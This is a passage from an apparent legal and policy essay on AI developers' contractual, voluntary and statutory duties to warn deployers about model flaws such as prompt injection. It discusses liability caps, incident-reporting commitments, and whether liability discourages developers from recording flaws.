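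The suspension terms favour the developer. Anthropic's, for example, excluded liability for losses from a suspension. This exclusion is defensible when the developer has to act within an hour, but it also leaves a customer with no claim if the developer suspends their access by mistake and takes a week to notice.

Standard terms also cap what the developer pays if it breaks a promise, commonly at the fees the deployer paid in the previous 12 months. At a cent a message, the clinic company pays about $219,000 a year. On the earlier figures, one attack on the clinics would cost about $4.5 million, so the developer would pay at most about 5% of the loss.

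Large customers can negotiate better terms. A short clause could require the developer to give the kind of notice described earlier within a day of confirming a flaw that could expose the customer's users. If the developer refuses, the customer at least learns that it may not get prompt notice.

### Voluntary promises

Developers have made few voluntary promises to deployers either. The Future of Life Institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI in late 2025. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protections, and Google DeepMind said it "aims" to share information with governments about certain dangerous models. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported that it could restore an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. That ability might matter more to deployers than either promise,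 but it is not a commitment.

A voluntary promise can gain legal force if it misleads people. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models and agents. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses the company of developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and of making misleading public statements about safety. If the claim about misleading statements succeeds, a developer that advertises prompt security notices and never sends them might face a similar suit. But the state would bring that suit, and deployers would benefit only if it changed the developer's behavior.

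There is a risk that developers will respond by promising less. If they draft their safety pages with lawsuits in mind, they will probably write "we aim to" instead of "we will".

### Does liability discourage developers from recording flaws?

A more general objection to binding duties is that they may make developers search less thoroughly for flaws. If a developer is liable only for what it knew, each written record of a flaw is evidence against it. Its lawyers may prefer that staff discuss the problem by phone, or that nobody run the test at all. Deployers would then have a legal right to information that was never recorded or never found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave thought that fear of lawsuits already affects how developers grade reports.

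The objection is stronger for some flaws than for others. Suppose a developer faces a possible $10 million claim. If it investigates a flaw and writes it down, the chance that it would lose in court after an injury rises from 30% to 80%, but it also gets the opportunity to reduce the danger. (These figures are invented.)

| What the developer does | Chance of the injury | Expected cost if liability depends on knowledge | Expected cost if it is always liable |
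|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 10% | $300,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Records the flaw and fixes it well | 2% | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Records the flaw but can only reduce it a little | 6% | $480,000 | $600,000 |

If a developer has a good fix for a flaw, it benefits from recording the flaw whether liability is strict or depends on what the developer knew. If it has no good fix, as with prompt injection, liability that depends on knowledge gives it a reason not to look for flaws. Strict liability, the EU directive's approach, weakens that incentive but doesn't quite remove it, because a record can still help a claimant prove that the defect existed. Strict liability also makes careful developers pay, and some may stop selling to clinics.

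A developer can also have a duty to act on a flaw it didn't know about. Section 10 of the Restatement covers a seller that "reasonably should know" of a risk, and Article 20 of the AI Act covers a provider with "reason to consider" that its system breaks the rules. A developer that had received three reports about hidden text could hardly claim ignorance because it hadn't opened them. These standards are harder to apply to a flaw that only an expensive test would reveal, since a court would have to decide which tests a reasonable developer runs.

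Some laws also limit how a notice can be used against the developer that gives it. Under Article 17 of the Cyber Resilience Act, notifying the authorities does not in itself increase a manufacturer's liability. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission likewise does not consider incident reports under the AI Act to be admissions of wrongdoing. US federal courts generally do not let claimants use a later repair or warning as proof that a product was defective. These protections are limited, because claimants may still be able to use the facts in a report, but they remove much of a developer's reason to stay silent about a known flaw.

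The law can also require developers to keep records. Signatories of the EU's AI code of practice must keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years. Extending this requirement to confirmed flaws would help, though a developer could still avoid it by not confirming them.

The objection therefore seems to support protecting warnings rather than having no duty to warn. The best rule would probably give a developer some protection if it notified its deployers promptly, but none if it notified them late. The clinic company would lose a little, since the notice would be weaker evidence in a later lawsuit, but it would have a chance to disconnect the records before it was harmed.
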